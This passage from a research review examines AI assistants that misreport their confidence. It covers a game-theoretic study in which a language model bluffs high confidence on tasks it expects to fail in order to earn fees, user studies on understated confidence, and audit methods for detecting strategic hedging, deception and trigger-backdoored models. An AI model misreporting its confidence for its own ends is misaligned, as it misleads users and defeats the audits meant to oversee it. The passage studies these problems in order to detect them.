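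The understatement makes these users' estimates less precise but doesn't lower them on average. They estimate 90% a fifth of the time and 40% otherwise, which averages to 50%, the same as the assistant's own average. A user whose assistant is 79% confident of a loss will put the chance at 40%, which is much too low, while one whose assistant is 81% confident will put it at 90%. If the assistant aimed to keep users' confidence 25 points or more below its own, it could convey nothing.

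All of this assumes that users know the assistant's aim, but hardly anyone in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment suspected it. Exaggerated hedging can still lower the confidence of users who don't know the aim, until they learn that the assistant overstates its uncertainty.

### The Confidence Game

Doula and colleagues treated the assistant's signalling rule as fixed and studied how users respond to it. *The Confidence Game* instead models an AI agent that chooses what confidence to report for its own benefit. The game has two rounds. In each, a user has a task worth 1.00 to her. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.50 and always succeed, or pay the agent 0.10 to attempt it. Delegating is worthwhile only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%, because that chance minus the 0.10 fee must exceed the 0.50 she would gain by doing the task herself.

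The agent privately learns whether the task is easy for it (an 85% chance of success) or hard (a 15% chance of success), then reports high or low confidence. Honest agents always report truthfully, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most fees over the two rounds. Agents also differ in ability, and 80% of tasks are easy for able agents but only 20% for the rest. The user sees the agent's report, but she must delegate the task to learn whether the agent succeeds. She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or able, and she updates her beliefs about both after each round.

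Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this game. Suppose the user believes every agent reports truthfully. If an agent reports high confidence and then fails, she will blame bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence and collect the fee without damaging its reputation. In the last round, it no longer needs to protect its reputation, so it reports high confidence whenever that will win the fee.

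Reputation limits bluffing in the first round only for some agents. If the user's trust would survive a failure, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end the user's trust, the agent still bluffs on every hard task when the first round accounts for more than about 46% of its total payoff. Otherwise, it bluffs on only some of them.

A strategic agent can also have a reason to understate its confidence. If the user does the task herself, she never sees the agent fail, so a low report can protect its reputation. But understating helps the agent only if she treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one. Honest agents make this harder because they report high confidence on every easy task, which links high reports to success. Strategic agents can reverse the link only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest. Even then, the agents that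 understate on easy tasks must overstate on some hard ones. In this equilibrium, the user associates low reports with success. This is very different from an assistant hedging so that she will think for herself.

### How a language model played the game

The researchers put gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so any gap between that figure and the one it reported came from the incentives, not a poor estimate. They tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on each round, showing the model each easy and hard task 20 times.

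The model reported low confidence on fewer than 2% of the easy tasks. That was too few low reports to test the theorem about understatement, so their rarity is not evidence against it. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It bluffed less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how secure its own reputation was.

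The prompt called the model a strategic agent, told it to maximise its payoff and explained that its signal need not match the truth, so these results don't show that the model misreports its confidence spontaneously. The rate of bluffing ranged from 56% to 86% across the five main versions of the prompt. A developer could shift this rate in either direction with instructions that users never see.

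The researchers then calculated how much a user would lose over the two rounds because of this behaviour. If she took the reports at face value, she would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent chose its reports, she would still lose about 48%, because 71% of the original loss came from information that the reports no longer contained. The calculation assumes that strategic agents always report high confidence in the second round. The researchers did not measure this behaviour, which accounts for much of the total loss.

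The loss from the uniform hedge can be divided in the same way. A user who takes the hedge at face value loses all eight points that honest labels would have added. Users who understand the policy recover one of those points but not the other seven.

More capable agents reduced the user's loss but did not eliminate it. When every agent was strategic, the loss to a user who took reports at face value fell from 562% of the possible gains with no able agents to 36% with only able agents. A loss above 100% means she would have been better off without the agent.

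The main limit of *The Confidence Game* for understanding strategic hedging is that its agent earns a fee when the user delegates, so the agent's incentives mostly favour overstatement. The paper does not model a well-meaning assistant that understates its confidence to protect the user's judgment, so its predictions about when agents misreport don't apply to one. Its analysis of lost information still applies, because a report that no longer separates strong answers from weak ones is equally uninformative whatever the motive.

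### How people respond to understated confidence

The theory assumes users who update their beliefs perfectly. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how real people respond to understated figures. In the first of two experiments, 126 people identified photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and its percentage confidence, then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice tasks and a survey, participants did 30 more tasks without feedback.

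The second experiment, with another 126 people, differed only in the practice stage. The researchers told participants whether the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and explained the term with an example. After each practice task, participants also learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end they learned how accurate they and the AI had been.

| Average confidence that the AI stated | 60% | 70% | 80% |
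| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopted its advice, participants not told | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy, participants not told | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Adopted its advice, participants told | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy, participants told | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

An understatement of only ten points nearly halved the benefit of the advice. Without being told, only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and most people with a miscalibrated AI thought its confidence was about right.

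Telling people about the AI's underconfidence helped them notice it but did not improve their decisions. With the explanation and feedback, 32 of 42 participants recognised the underconfidence, yet they used the AI's advice barely more and benefited barely more from it. They also trusted its predictions less than participants in the first experiment had, although the explanation implied that an unconfident AI performed better than its stated confidence suggested. Li and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the AI's low confidence as a lack of skill or motivation, as they might with a coworker.

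This matters for the idea that users can consent to understated forecasts and correct for them when needed. Most participants here knew the direction of the error, and the feedback gave them a rough idea of its size, but they still didn't correct for it. The comparison between told and untold groups is weaker than the comparisons within each experiment, because the researchers ran the two experiments separately and did not randomly assign people between them.

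### How a few hedges affect later trust

An assistant may hedge strategically only now and then, perhaps when a user seems about to make a large investment. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examines how a few misjudged confidence figures affect users' later behavior. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment, and then learned the outcome.

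One group saw 60 confidence figures that were all a good guide to which answers were right. Two other groups saw ten such figures, then five misleading ones, then 45 more good ones. The misleading figures showed either 10% to 40% confidence in right answers or 70% to 100% confidence in wrong ones.

Five understated answers lowered people's later bets, though less than five overstated ones did. People then earned 5.2 cents a question if they had seen no misleading figures, 4.2 after understatement and 4.0 after overstatement. Understatement therefore reduced earnings almost as much as overstatement, even though trust fell less. The misleading answers were extreme, so an assistant that said "75%" instead of 90% might do less harm.

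Distrust can also spread to other subjects. In another experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues gave people overconfident wrong answers about either mathematics or trivia. People then bet less on both kinds of question, with a larger drop on the affected kind. The team didn't run this test with understated answers. If distrust caused by understatement spreads in the same way, an assistant that hedges its financial forecasts might also lose influence when it gives medical advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that overstated confidence could improve decisions but, as Dhuliawala's team notes, did not study such effects over time.

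Even the good confidence figures in this experiment were understated. The AI was right 70% of the time, but the ranges from which the researchers drew its confidence imply an average of about 57%. People who saw only these figures still judged 89% of the answers correctly, because right answers usually came with higher confidence than wrong ones and because they learned the outcome every time.

### Whether people can learn to correct for it

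Newer work supports the view that people can learn to correct a consistent understatement if they get enough feedback. In Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 people judged whether an AI had correctly said which colour of dot was more common on a screen. The colours were in fact equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time, and participants found out after each of 50 trials whether they had judged it correctly.

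| What the AI's confidence was like | Accuracy, first ten trials | Accuracy, last ten trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Understated | 62% | 88% |
| Overstated | 55% | 87% |
| Reversed, with low confidence on right answers | 42% | 69% |

In the understated condition, participants had to learn that any confidence above about 25% meant the answer was probably right. By the end, they did as well as people who had seen the standard figures. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn, and 44% of participants in that group never used it well.

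Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula for the accuracy v that a person infers from a stated confidence c:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is their sensitivity to changes in its confidence. When the AI states 50%, the last term is zero and only b matters. In the understated condition, b rose from 0.57 to 2.5 on average. So people initially took a stated 50% to mean about a 64% chance of being right, and after 50 trials they took it to mean about 92%.

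This result seems to conflict with the city experiment, where people failed to correct for a small understatement even after the researchers pointed it out. But the dot experiment gave people 50 rounds of feedback instead of ten, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect judge would have been right 97% of the time. Participants also had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing. Jones and colleagues likewise found that people adjusted how much they relied on an assistant to match its record only when they learned the correct answers.

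If a developer makes an assistant understate its confidence by a fixed amount, the effect depends on how quickly users get feedback. When feedback is quick, users can learn to correct for the understatement, which will then stop reducing their reliance on the assistant unless the developer exaggerates it further. When feedback is slow, as with restaurant recommendations, the understatement will keep reducing reliance, but users will go on rejecting good advice without finding out that it was good.

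### Whether anyone could detect inflated hedging

Users who ask only a few questions are badly placed to notice inflated hedges, but an auditor with many answers could check whether hedged answers are right more often than readers expect. Suppose readers take a hedge to mean a 60% chance of being right, but hedged answers are right 75% of the time. An auditor would need about 80 hedged answers with known outcomes to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor couldn't tell from accuracy alone whether the assistant was exaggerating its doubt or honestly underrating itself, and would also need some evidence of its actual confidence.

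#### Comparing a direct question with a conversation

The audit proposed earlier can provide evidence by comparing the confidence figure an assistant gives on direct request with its wording in conversation. *The Confidence Game* is a template for this audit. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once with a plain request for an answer and a confidence figure, and once inside the delegation game. They ran 1,088 of these pairs, using 478 different questions.

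| | Asked directly | Asked in the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Difference in confidence between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |

The game made the model more overconfident, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. To check for excessive hedging, an auditor would replace the game with a conversation in which a user is about to act. The auditor would ask readers what probability the model's wording conveys, then check whether it is lower than the probability the model gives when asked directly. The conversation and the direct question would have to contain the same facts, because anything the user adds could legitimately change the forecast.

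In the mathematics test, accuracy also fell in the game, and the researchers could not establish why. A change of setting can therefore alter a model's answers as well as its stated confidence, so the auditor has to compare both. The direct figure is also an imperfect measure of what the model knows, since it was already almost ten points too high.

The comparison would miss small differences and models that recognise the audit. It would also miss an assistant that hedges everywhere, because its direct figure would be too low by the same amount.

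Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, tested a related method on false answers. They asked open models how likely their answer was to be correct ("belief") and how firmly they could defend it ("commitment"). When models gave deceptive answers, they often reported low belief but higher commitment. Low belief separated deceptive answers from others with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the researchers had requested false answers, and up to 0.89 when models deceived without being asked. Belief stayed low when the researchers showed the same model its answer in a fresh conversation, without the original instruction.

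An inflated hedge reverses this pattern, because the assistant believes its answer but sounds less sure than it is. To detect it, the auditor would have to look for doubtful wording alongside high reported belief rather than low belief. Asad and colleagues did not test this. They also found that some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely after a hidden trigger reported high belief in their false answers. Training can evidently change a model's report along with its behaviour, so a model trained to hedge might also learn to give a low figure when asked directly.

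#### Comparing words with internal measurements

An auditor can compare the confidence an assistant expresses with internal measurements, such as the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, instead of relying on the assistant's own report. But Terranova and colleagues, among others, have found that models' hedges often don't match these measurements even when nobody has asked the models to exaggerate their doubt, so a mismatch in one conversation is weak evidence of strategic hedging.

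Models' internal confidence seems to guide what they do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured models' confidence on 1,000 factual questions with four options, then asked the same questions with a fifth option of not answering. The models abstained more often when their confidence had been low. The researchers also altered the internal activity associated with confidence in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. The model abstained less when they raised this activity and more when they lowered it.

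An auditor could compare an assistant's words with its choices by telling it to answer only if it is more than 80% confident. If it answers the restaurant question under that rule but tells an investor who asks the same question "I'm not sure", the hedge is probably inflated. A model that recognised the test could still abstain to stay consistent with its hedge.

Kumaran and colleagues found that output probabilities and stated confidence both lose information present in the model's internal activity just before it answers. Stated confidence was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it helped predict abstention even after they had accounted for the probabilities. An auditor who used only one of these measures might therefore wrongly accuse a model of exaggerating, or miss a real exaggeration. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also raises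 the question of whether stated confidence reflects an evaluation of the answer or only how fluently the model produced it.

More detailed measurements might separate a model's knowledge from the doubt it expresses. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) treats expressed uncertainty as a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers can measure and adjust. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* supports this. Strengthening uncertainty features in a small model made its answers about improbable events steadily more doubtful but changed its answers about probable events much less. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that models represent calibration and stated confidence in separate directions.

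An auditor could track both directions while changing only whether the user is about to act. The combinations would point to different explanations:

| When the user is about to act | Internal confidence unchanged | Internal confidence lower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording becomes more doubtful | Probably strategic hedging | The model's estimate may have changed |
| Wording stays the same | No sign of strategic hedging, though the model may hedge too much everywhere | The wording fails to reflect a change in the estimate |

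This test needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial systems. It also needs measurements that work for the subject in question. Researchers usually develop these measurements on questions with known answers, and one that works on trivia may fail on forecasts about restaurants. Even strong evidence of strategic hedging would not show whether the developer intended it or training produced it by accident.

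Internal measurements would also miss overstated doubt that is added outside the model. If a developer converts each confidence score into a phrase in a separate step, the model's score can be an accurate 90% while the user reads "I'm not sure". An auditor would have to inspect the table that pairs scores with phrases. If the developer instead instructs the model to sound doubtful whenever someone is about to invest, the quickest check is to read the instruction.
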